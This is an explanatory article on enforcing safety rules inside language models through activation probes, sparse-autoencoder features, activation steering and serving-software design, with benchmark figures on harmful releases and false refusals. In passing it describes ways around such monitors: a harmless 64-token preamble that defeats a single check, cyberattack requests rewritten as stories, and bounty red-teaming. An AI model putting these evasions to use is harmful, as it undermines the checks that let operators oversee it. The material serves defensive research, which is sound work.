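# Policy rules that act inside a machine-learning model

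## What does it mean to apply a rule inside a model?

A policy rule for an AI system pairs a condition with an action in a form that a machine can apply, such as "if a request is of a certain kind, refuse it." Most systems apply their rules at the boundary of the model, where text, images or tool calls (instructions to other software) enter or leave it. A filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The filter does not check what the model computes in between.

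A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation on lists of numbers. Whoever runs the calculation can inspect or change the numbers while it is under way, or change the network that produces them. Rules that work in these ways act inside the model. They can use information that never appears in the text, and they can take effect before there is any text to filter. They are also harder to write, because the operator starts without a list of what the numbers mean.

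A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which determine how the network computes and stay the same from one request to the next. The network computes activations at its intermediate layers for each input, so they vary with the input.

### One request through a transformer

Suppose a user types "How do I get into a server without the password?" Software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, in a step called embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

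In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers do not replace the vector that they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the output of all the layers so far. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a second part known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x is the stream on entry to a layer, then leaving aside some rescaling the layer computes

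y = x + attention(x), and then z = y + MLP(y),

and passes z on. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that what earlier layers computed about "server" can reach the position of "password". The MLP works on each position separately. GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96 such layers.

After the last layer, a multiplication called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The system converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A 300-token answer takes 300 passes, and on each pass every layer produces activations that a rule could use.

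In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating function chooses a few of them to run for each token. This choice is called routing. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the usual design the gating function learns from all of the training data. Routing is usually meant to save computation, and it applies a policy only if someone adds one.

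Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so a rule can read at a late layer what an early layer computed. A change to the stream at one layer also reaches every later layer. A single number in the stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A rule's condition therefore usually refers to a direction in the stream, which is a weighted combination of many of its numbers. The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether a given property is present.

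Many signals also have to share the stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions have written into the stream. Elhage and colleagues did their detailed analysis on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so their work did not show how to separate the signals in a large model. Later researchers built sparse autoencoders to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a great many. Some of these features track a single concept. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attached a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from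 Google, and wrote rules that use 15 of those features.

The inside of a model is everything between the tokens going in and the chosen token coming out. Many operators write their rules into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These rules are outside the model because they enter as text, and they share the model's context with any text an attacker supplies. Inside the model, almost any intermediate result can be inspected, but in practice people pick a few points. For example, Zhang and colleagues read the input to the MLP of layer 24 in one model and the residual stream after layer 22 in another.

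### Conditions, actions and the two jobs in between

*Terminology for Policy-Based Management* (Westerinen, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2001), a network engineering glossary for internet standards, defines a policy rule as a set of actions bound to a set of conditions, which determine whether the actions take place. It also distinguishes a policy decision point, which works out what the rules require in a given case, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for access control.

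When someone scans a badge at an office door's card reader, a server checks whether the badge is valid, and the lock opens or stays shut. The lock doesn't store the list of employees, so the company can change the list without touching the lock.

The same split between deciding and enforcing is visible inside some models. When a probe reports a score, a rule decides by comparing the score with a threshold, and the software that serves the model enforces the decision by withholding the answer. Zhang and colleagues build their system on this separation, which they take from the security modules of the Linux kernel. When a developer has instead trained the model to refuse, both functions are spread over the weights rather than held in separate components, and the only way to find out what the rule does is to test the model with requests.

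In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the learned behaviour of a system, but in government it means something much broader. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. By that definition, the EU's data protection law is not a policy until someone breaks it down into smaller requirements. Westerinen and colleagues call this kind of step policy translation, the conversion of a goal in business language into settings for a device. The translation is long for rules inside a model, because a sentence in a policy document has to become a threshold on a direction in the residual stream.

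### An example rule

One example is the rule *refuse working instructions for breaking into computer systems, except to verified security staff.* The first half comes from Zhang and colleagues, who imagine an operator that wants this restriction even where the model itself does not reliably refuse. A company with its own security team would soon ask for an exception like the one in the second half.

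It is unclear what counts as working instructions for a break-in. A general account of how attackers guess passwords is probably fine, while a script that runs against a named company's login page probably isn't. Harder cases include an administrator locked out of her own router, a student doing an exercise on a deliberately vulnerable machine, and a novelist who wants an accurate hacking scene. Careful people applying the rule would disagree on some of these, and engineering can't resolve that disagreement. Baracaldo calls such definitions fuzzy, giving "prevent hateful speech" as an example, and contrasts them with strict ones, such as a list of forbidden words.

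The company can determine exactly whether a user is verified by checking its record of security staff. Computer security has an established method for such conditions, called attribute-based access control. As Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define it for US federal agencies, the system grants or denies an operation by evaluating attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against the policy.

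Put together, the rule has roughly this form:

refuse if s > t and the user is not in the staff record,

where s is a score for how strongly the request or the answer resembles break-in instructions, and t is a threshold. The two tests fail in different ways. If the operator lowers t, fewer harmful requests obtain a harmful answer but more harmless ones end in a refusal. Researchers measure these as the attack success rate and the false-refusal rate, and a rule with a vague condition always has to trade one against the other. The staff test has no threshold to adjust. It can go wrong through an out-of-date record or a stolen login, but not because a request was worded cleverly.

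The exception also depends on the user's staff record, which sits in a database outside the model. If a user types "I work in security", the activations may well represent this claim, and a probe might detect it, but that does not verify the claim. An internal rule can apply the exception correctly only if the serving system supplies the user's status through a channel that the user's text cannot affect.

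The exception also raises a smaller problem of how to write it. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a rule can only refuse or terminate a request, not grant permission or cancel another rule. This is a sensible precaution, because adding a rule cannot make the system less strict. But it means the operator cannot write the exception as a second rule that lets security staff through. The operator has to include it in the refusal rule's condition or run a separate policy for staff.

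### Shallow filters and deeper changes

Early work on content moderation mentioned regulating a generative model from within, but mostly left it for later. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research paper on text-to-image systems, lists three places to intervene: the training data, the model itself ("in-model controls"), and filters on input and output. Its example of an in-model control is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's outputs guide further training. The paper then sets aside changes to the data and the model because new data and retraining are slow and expensive, while a filter gives results at once.

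Gorwa and Veale (2024) divide this list differently in *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of platforms where people share models. In their division, deep interventions change how the model operates, through its parameters or through curated training data. Shallow interventions leave its calculations unchanged and put guardrails around its use, such as a list of blocked keywords. Gorwa and Veale also note that a filter is code separate from the model, so anyone with a copy of the model can usually delete it.

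That distinction remains useful, but it does not sort internal rules very well. A probe reads activations deep inside the network but does not change the calculation, so it would count as shallow by Gorwa and Veale's test. Like the filter, it is also easy to delete, because the code that reads the activations is separate from the model. Changing the activations while the model runs is hard to classify too, because it alters the calculation but leaves the parameters as they were. Whether a rule acts inside the model is therefore a separate question from whether it is hard to remove.

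A second line of work started from access control. Tiwari and colleagues consider a company that trains a code-completion model on all its internal repositories, although each engineer is allowed to see only some of them. The model may then reveal code to people who should not see it, but training it only on code that everyone is allowed to see would make its suggestions worse. An output filter would not help much, since it would have to identify which repository had influenced a suggestion from just a few lines of code.

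So they put the requirement on the model. The company divides its training data into domains, say one per repository, and each user has a list of permitted domains. Now imagine two training sets that are identical on the permitted domains and different everywhere else. A model trained on the one must give this user the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a model trained on the other. In symbols, if D and D′ agree on every domain in the access list a, then for every query x

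M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

Security researchers call this condition non-interference. Training a separate model for each possible access list would satisfy it, but m domains allow up to 2^m lists, or over a million for 20 domains. Tiwari and colleagues instead train one expert per domain and use the access list to determine which experts may run for each request.

This demand is stricter and narrower than any in the moderation literature. It concerns only where the information in an answer came from, so break-in instructions that the model learned from public web pages would satisfy it.

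### Four kinds of intervention

For rules that act inside a model it is more useful to ask what the intervention does to the network. There are four possibilities.

A **read-and-stop** rule does not alter the model's own calculation. The serving software copies the activations at a chosen layer, and a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature turns them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or cuts it off. Zhang and colleagues describe two schedules for the check. It can run after every token or only once, for instance after the 64th token of the answer. A single check takes little compute but leaves all later tokens unexamined. A 40-token answer would end before that check, so the policy must specify in advance what happens to such answers.

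Activation steering applies a rule by adding, removing or rescaling a direction in the model's activations while the model runs. In the simplest version, the system replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. For the example rule, v might be a direction associated with refusals. The model then produces a different answer, so the system doesn't need to withhold anything. Baracaldo mentions steering as an example of enforcement within the model and classes it as a soft mechanism, meaning that it works with some probability but carries no guarantee.

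A developer can **change the weights** by training the model further so that it refuses break-in requests, or by trying to remove the knowledge altogether, which is called unlearning. The rule then needs no extra computation when the model runs. However, it applies equally to security staff and strangers, because both use the same weights. To make an exception for security staff, the developer must either keep two versions of the model or train it to respond to some mark of status in the input, and then protect that mark from forgery.

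**A rule can switch components on or off.** The components may be experts, or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator can attach to a model or detach from it. One could train an adapter on material about attacking systems and attach it only for verified staff. The system then has to check only the exact part of the example rule at run time, which is whether the user is verified. Somebody has to settle the vague part earlier, by deciding which documents count as attack material. The arrangement fails if the main model learned the same things elsewhere.

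The four differ in when they act and in what they require.

| Intervention | When it acts | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read and stop | While the model answers: once per request, or at every token | Activations as the model runs, and control over the release of the answer |
| Change activations | While the model answers, usually at every token; the system can turn it on for some requests only | The ability to overwrite activations in mid-calculation |
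| Change weights | Before deployment | The weights, and usually training data and computing power |
| Switch components | Per request for an access policy; per token in ordinary expert routing | A model with separable parts, and control over the gate or the attachment of adapters |

These methods can be combined. For example, a probe can turn steering on only when its score is high. Westerinen and colleagues distinguish provisioned policies, which configure a device before any events occur, from outsourced policies, where the device queries another component each time an event occurs. A change of weights resembles a provisioned policy, while a probe with a separate decision component resembles an outsourced one. An operator can replace a probe's threshold in an afternoon, but replacing a rule in the weights requires another round of training.

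The access column also shows who can use each method. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the end user who sends queries, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds other software around it. These are often different parties. A deployer, or operator, that has the weights on its own machines can in principle use all four interventions, though the last depends on how the developer built the model. An operator that rents the model from the developer and exchanges only text with it cannot install any of the four itself. It can only write rules at the boundary or use whatever internal controls the developer offers.

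## Can a rule read the model's internal state and stop the answer?

A rule can read a model's internal state and stop its answer. Researchers have built such rules for small open models, and Anthropic and Google have both published work on versions for their own products. Most research has focused on the detector that scores the activations, but the rule also depends on the serving software to withhold the answer, and a fault in that software can make the rule completely ineffective.

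### Turning activations into a score

The simplest detector is a linear probe. It takes an activation h, a list of numbers from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

m = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b, or m = w·h + b for short.

The weights w and the offset b are learned from activations labeled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless". The result m, called the margin, is positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other, and its absolute value grows with the distance from that boundary. The rule triggers a refusal if m is greater than the threshold t. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the margin is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.4 would lead to a refusal. Many researchers first convert the margin into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), which makes it look like a probability but doesn't change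 how the examples rank.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes like this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 15 kinds of harm. Each probe has its own weights and threshold.

An answer has hundreds of tokens, each with its own margin. The rule has to combine these margins, and its error rates depend heavily on how it does so. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is close to the example rule about break-in instructions. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. One design that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected for further tests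 takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also smooth the scores in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They average the margin over 16 tokens during training and keep a running average when the probe is in use, so a single odd token does not stop an answer. Their training data label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless but do not show where the harm starts. Because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half on that sentence. The researchers instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty.

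### Rules that name a feature

A rule can use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. It can also use a transcoder, a related network that reads the input of an MLP and reproduces its output through a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a value at each token, and the rule compares that value with a threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a rule lists a few features and fires when enough of them have reached their thresholds at some point in the answer:

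refuse if (number of listed features whose highest value so far is at least θ_j) / n ≥ q,

where n is the number of features in the list, θ_j is the threshold for feature j, and q is the fraction required. In the transcoder and the autoencoder that they used, each feature can be calculated separately, so the server only computes the ones that the rules mention. For the transcoder that means 15 features out of 163,840.

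Other researchers had released both networks for general use, without safety in mind. Zhang and colleagues searched for features that responded to harmful prompts in a given category but not to benign ones, and set the thresholds in the same search. So the link between a feature and a category of harm is statistical, as with a probe.

Some of the resulting rules are quite precise. The tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses safe questions that merely sound dangerous. The transcoder's cybercrime rule fired on 89% of cybercrime prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. Used alone, it cut the attack success rate on cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%. Rules for book text and song lyrics each fired on 92 to 96% of requests for their own kind of text and on at most 2% of the others. The autoencoder's rule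 for illegal activity did much worse, firing on 33% of prompts in its own category and 37% of prompts about chemical and biological weapons.

*GAVEL* (2026) comes closer to written rules. It breaks a behaviour into "cognitive elements", internal concepts that a detector reads from the activations, and combines them with logical operators. Different organisations could share the elements and write their own rules with them. A policy team may find such a rule easier to discuss than a vector of weights, but each element still depends on a detector that can be wrong.

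### Keeping the evidence with the right request

A detector's result stops an answer only when the serving software acts on it. Zhang and colleagues built their framework, Language Model Security Modules, around three tasks this software must perform for every detector: keep the evidence with the right request, run the checks declared in the policy, and release text only as those checks allow.

It is difficult to match a detector's evidence to the right request because a server answers many users at once. In continuous batching, the serving engine advances all active requests in a single pass, and each request has a row in a shared array. When an answer finishes, a new request takes its row, and other requests may move to different rows. A detector that keeps a running score for "row 7" can therefore add one user's evidence to another's.

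Zhang and colleagues introduced this fault on purpose to measure the damage. They tied the running state to the row instead of the request, removed the step that clears the state when a new request arrives, and sent each of 852 prompts twice. With a check at every token, 904 of the 1,704 decisions changed. In 878 cases, the server released an answer to a HarmBench prompt that the same policy had refused when the state was kept correctly. Some of those answers were probably harmless, since Qwen3-4B declines many HarmBench prompts by itself, but the rule had failed in every case. The detector and thresholds were unchanged, and the traffic contained no attempt to exploit the fault. When they tied the state to each request's identifier, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 request executions.

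A smaller remaining problem was that the probe policies made different decisions on two copies of the same prompt in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs when the copies ran alongside different requests. Rounding inside the GPU depends slightly on which requests share a batch, and this can change both the answer and its score. The experiments used vLLM, an open-source serving engine with a slower mode that removes this effect. In that mode, the two copies received the same decision in all 5,964 pairs.

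The second duty exists because serving engines save time by skipping work. They replay recorded sequences of GPU operations without running the original Python code, and they reuse stored results for prompts that start the same way. A detector attached to the skipped code never runs, so if the software releases an answer whenever there is no alarm, it releases everything.

Zhang and colleagues guard against this by storing a step number with the activations when they are captured. If the number is not the expected one, the reading is out of date. Each request ends with one of three outcomes: the checks were complete, the answer ended before a check, or a check failed to run. A failure always leads to a fixed refusal. To test this, they removed the capture from 384 requests and a single observation from 32 others, and all 416 ended in the refusal. This also protected the single-check policy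 from the row fault, because the missing evidence led to refusals for the affected requests.

For the third duty, a gate holds the text back until the required checks are complete. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, the user sees nothing until the whole answer has been generated. An operator could instead release each token once the checks that cover it are finished, but the user may then read part of an answer that is later refused. A check on the prompt avoids the delay. *PGuard* (2026), a detector for models that handle both text and images, produces a verdict on the request before the answer begins and then scores the answer token by token, using separate thresholds for the two stages.

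### One check or a check at every token

In Zhang and colleagues' design, a policy can check an answer either once at token 64 or at every token. The single check combines evidence from the prompt, tokens 1 to 32, and tokens 33 to 64. The continuous check keeps a running summary and stops the answer at the first score above the threshold, which happened after a median of 14 tokens.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that got a refusal. All figures are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs.

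| Policy | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 39.4 | 6.6 | 43.2 | 0.8 |
| One check at token 64 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Check at every token | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |

Checking more often did not help much. It was slightly better on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, and worse on everything else. One likely reason is that a decision at token 14 rests on less evidence than a decision at token 64. Another is that every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for independent checks. If each has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

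1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Scores at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real increase is smaller, but an operator still has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for the whole answer rather than for a single token.

Even a threshold set this way can be wrong on new data. Gao monitored an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing hidden malicious instructions, and treated ten attempts at the same task as one case. Thresholds intended to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. Another of Gao's monitors ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao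 had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small to validate an alarm policy, but it does show why a ranking score is a poor predictor of how a rule will perform.

An attacker could get around the single check by asking for a harmless introduction of 64 tokens followed by the real answer. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark prompts come from existing collections, so nobody wrote them to exploit its timing.

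### Why rules that only restrict can be combined

Because rules in Zhang and colleagues' framework can only restrict, an operator can combine them safely. If rule A stops one set of answers and rule B stops another, together they stop every answer in either set, whatever order the software evaluates them in. The order only determines which rule appears in the log and which rule's action applies. If rules could also grant permission, a badly placed exception could cancel a refusal that someone else had written. A rule that steers the model would interfere with other rules by changing the activations they read.

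The feature rules are also easy to test because their scores depend on the highest value each feature reaches, which can only rise during an answer. The operator can run the model once with all rules switched off, record the highest values, and then work out which answers any combination of rules would have stopped. These predictions were within one percentage point of the results with the rules switched on.

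Adding a rule never causes a harmful answer to get out, but the rules' false refusals add up. On its own, the transcoder's rule for book text raised refusals on XSTest by 7 points, so an operator with no interest in copyright would do better to leave it off.

### How good are the results?

Attack success on HarmBench fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, and this large drop does not seem to come from testing on behaviours used during development. On 224 prompts whose behaviours Zhang and colleagues had not used during development, it fell from 36.2% to 2.2%. The remaining success rate depends on which classifier judges the answers. The attack success rates in the table come from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. HarmBench's own classifier was stricter and rated 50.1% of answers as harmful without the rule and 8.4% with it. Another classifier, WildGuard, judged the XSTest refusals.

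Llama Guard 3 is the natural comparison because many operators already use it as an output filter. Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard to judge both defences so that Llama Guard would not be evaluating itself. This choice of judge is why the single-check policy scores 1.7% on HarmBench here rather than 3.3%.

| Defence | Harmful answers released, HarmBench | Harmful answers released, WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Added time |
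|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 output filter | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Internal rule, one check | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The internal rule let through about half as much harmful text as the filter and took less time, but it refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. A stricter filter setting might have narrowed the gap in harmful text, so the table does not prove that reading activations is better than reading text. Adding the filter to the internal rule (last row) removed more than half of the remaining harmful answers and hardly raised false refusals, so the two defences must often miss different things. The combination took only slightly longer than the filter alone, since the filter has very little to read when the internal rule has replaced an answer with a short refusal.

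### What it costs to read activations

A probe requires very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

However, reading the activations can slow the server. Researchers usually use a Python hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a hook makes the GPU wait for the main processor and stops the engine from using its optimised execution path. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a server running a single-check policy with a Python hook produced only 35 to 49% as many tokens per second as normal, so an operator would have needed two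 to three times as many GPUs for the same traffic.

They avoided this by including the capture in the recorded GPU operations and evaluating the rules on the GPU too. Every detector they tested then kept at least 96% of normal throughput. Sending the transcoder's feature values to the main processor for evaluation instead cut throughput to 22% of normal at the largest batch size.

Yu and colleagues solved a related problem with DMI-Lib, a tool that exports raw activations for any purpose. It copies them into a buffer on the GPU and moves them out in the background, which slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8% and live serving by about 6%. If the activations arrive faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, the tool either pauses the model or leaves some requests unrecorded. Researchers collecting data can accept those gaps, but an operator enforcing a rule can accept them only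 if the software refuses the requests it failed to observe.

The 96% figure comes from one GPU and a model with 4 billion parameters. The relative slowdown fell to between 0.6 and 1.4% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in runs that measured only speed. Zhang and colleagues' implementation does not yet support splitting a model across several GPUs, which the largest models require. It also does not support speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

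### A million requests

Most users of a public service are not trying to do anything harmful, so even a false-refusal rate of a few percent can block many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues also ran the single-check policy on 3,042 ordinary requests, and it intervened on 2.2% of them. Their other figures allow an estimate of the effect on a service with a million requests.

For this example, we assume that 0.1% of the requests are harmful and that the harmful ones are like those in HarmBench. The true share of harmful requests will differ from one service to another.

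- There are 1,000 harmful requests. Without the rule, 394 of them obtain a harmful answer, and with the rule 33 do. The rule prevents 361 harmful releases.
- There are 999,000 ordinary requests. The rule stops 2.2% of them, or about 22,000.

The service therefore stops about 61 ordinary requests for each harmful release that it prevents. For a harmful share s, the ratio is

0.022 × (1 − s) / (0.361 × s).

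With the same detector, it falls to about 6 if 1% of requests are harmful and rises to about 610 if 0.01% are.

A ratio of 61 to 1 may be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but not for preventing rude jokes. Almost all the interventions on ordinary requests involved open-ended prompts written by people, and none involved the school mathematics or programming tasks in the sample. A coding assistant would therefore probably stop far fewer than 22,000 requests, while a general chatbot could stop more.

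### Probes in production

One way to reduce this problem is to have the probe flag suspicious cases and a slower classifier decide them. Anthropic and Google both use this arrangement, called a cascade, in their published designs. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, notes that the two companies reached similar designs independently.

Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

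z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million requests, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The comparison with 22,000 is not fair, because Anthropic's rule covers a much narrower subject than Zhang and colleagues' 15 targets and the traffic was different. But a cascade clearly lets the probe be wrong quite often without many users noticing. The system also needed about one fortieth of the computing power of an earlier Anthropic design that ran a classifier on every exchange.

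Anthropic then paid people to attack it. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, but nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence, though it comes from the company that built the system. Experts working outside the bounty programme had broken an earlier cascade that had no probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

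Google's paper is about the harder case of cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much like the daily work of security staff. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper only studies probes that read the user's input, so it does not show how well a probe would stop an answer halfway through.

To account for the base-rate problem, Google set the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. At this threshold, the probe Google selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless short questions about security. It missed 8.6% of straightforward attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several messages.

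In Google's cascade, the software allows requests with a low probe score, acts on those with a high one, and asks Gemini 2.5 Flash about the ones in between. This gave a lower overall error than asking Gemini 2.5 Flash about every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

Zhang and colleagues point out that neither company's paper explains how its serving software keeps evidence with the right request or what happens when a check fails to run. The companies may handle both well, but outsiders cannot tell from the papers.

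### What the detector cannot catch

A read-and-stop rule can catch only what the model represents in its activations and the detector has learned to recognise. Suppose a company wants to prevent any discussion of an unannounced product code-named "Maple". The model has never come across the product, so it has no internal concept of it separate from its concept of the tree. A list of forbidden words would work better. A small model may also describe a dangerous procedure without representing that it is dangerous. A separate classifier can use knowledge that the model lacks in such cases, which is one reason to run one alongside the rule.

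The activations also don't give access to hidden facts about the user. The network computes them from its input text, so, as Gao shows, an ideal reader of the same text could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, a probe is useful because it reuses work the model has already done and adds little computation.

The detector can also miss something the model does represent. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, their selected probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

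Zhang and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers. They used existing benchmarks and single messages, and left conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results for later work. Their framework makes it easy to run several detectors on the same request, but they do not know whether that would make an adaptive attack harder.

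## Can a rule change the computation while the model is answering?

Activation steering changes the model's calculation, unlike the detectors in the previous section. An engineer can turn it into a policy rule by adding a condition, such as "if the prompt asks for help with a crime, push the activations towards refusal." Researchers have made such rules work on small open models, but they have also found that some of the rules stop the same models from solving school mathematics problems.

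### From two sets of examples to a direction

To find a direction for refusal, an engineer collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. She runs the model on all of them and records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt. Then she averages each set and takes the difference:

v = mean of h over refused prompts − mean of h over answered prompts.

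The serving software then applies the update from the first section, h′ = h + αv, at the chosen layer.

According to *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the usual way to obtain a refusal direction is to subtract the mean activation of answered prompts from the mean activation of refused prompts. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Two refused prompts have activations (1, 5) and (3, 7), with a mean of (2, 6), and two answered prompts have (2, 2) and (4, 2), with a mean of (3, 2). Then v = (−1, 4). A new request has h = (4, 3), which is closer to the answered prompts. Adding αv with α = 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 5), which is closer to the refused prompts, and the later layers use this new activation.

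The engineer finds α by trial and error. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

When the software adds the vector to every request, the model refuses almost everything. Sheng and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The steered model resisted all their jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), but it fully answered only 4% of the safe questions in XSTest, down from 92%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same treatment cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 96% to 1%.

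### Adding a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, restrict the push to certain prompts. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which comes from prompts on the topic of the rule and prompts on other topics. The update is

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v, where s = sim(h, proj_c h).

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The function f is a switch: it equals 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise. Written out, s is |c·h| / (|c| |h|), so it measures what share of the activation's length lies along c. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through the tanh function, which changes the values somewhat.)

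To continue the example, let c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.7. The request "How do I get into a server without the password?" has h = (4, 3). Its length is 5 and the part along c has length 4, so s = 0.8. This is above θ, so the switch is on and the software changes the activation to (3.5, 5). A question about changing one's own password has h = (3, 4), which gives s = 0.6. This is below θ, so the activation stays the same.

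The software tests the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the test succeeds, the software adds v on every later pass. Testing once takes little computation, but if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer, the software doesn't steer that answer.

Lee and colleagues compute their vectors with principal component analysis instead of a difference of means. This method finds the direction along which the pooled examples vary most. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. For a general "harmful" condition, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the rule fires above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7, with the rule firing when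 s was below 0.048. For Zephyr, good thresholds lay between 0.4 and 0.6. A value of θ is therefore meaningful only for the model it was chosen for, and a company that changes models has to search again.

The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The 450 harmful prompts come from SORRY-Bench, a set covering 45 kinds of harm, and the 500 harmless ones come from Alpaca.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
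|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
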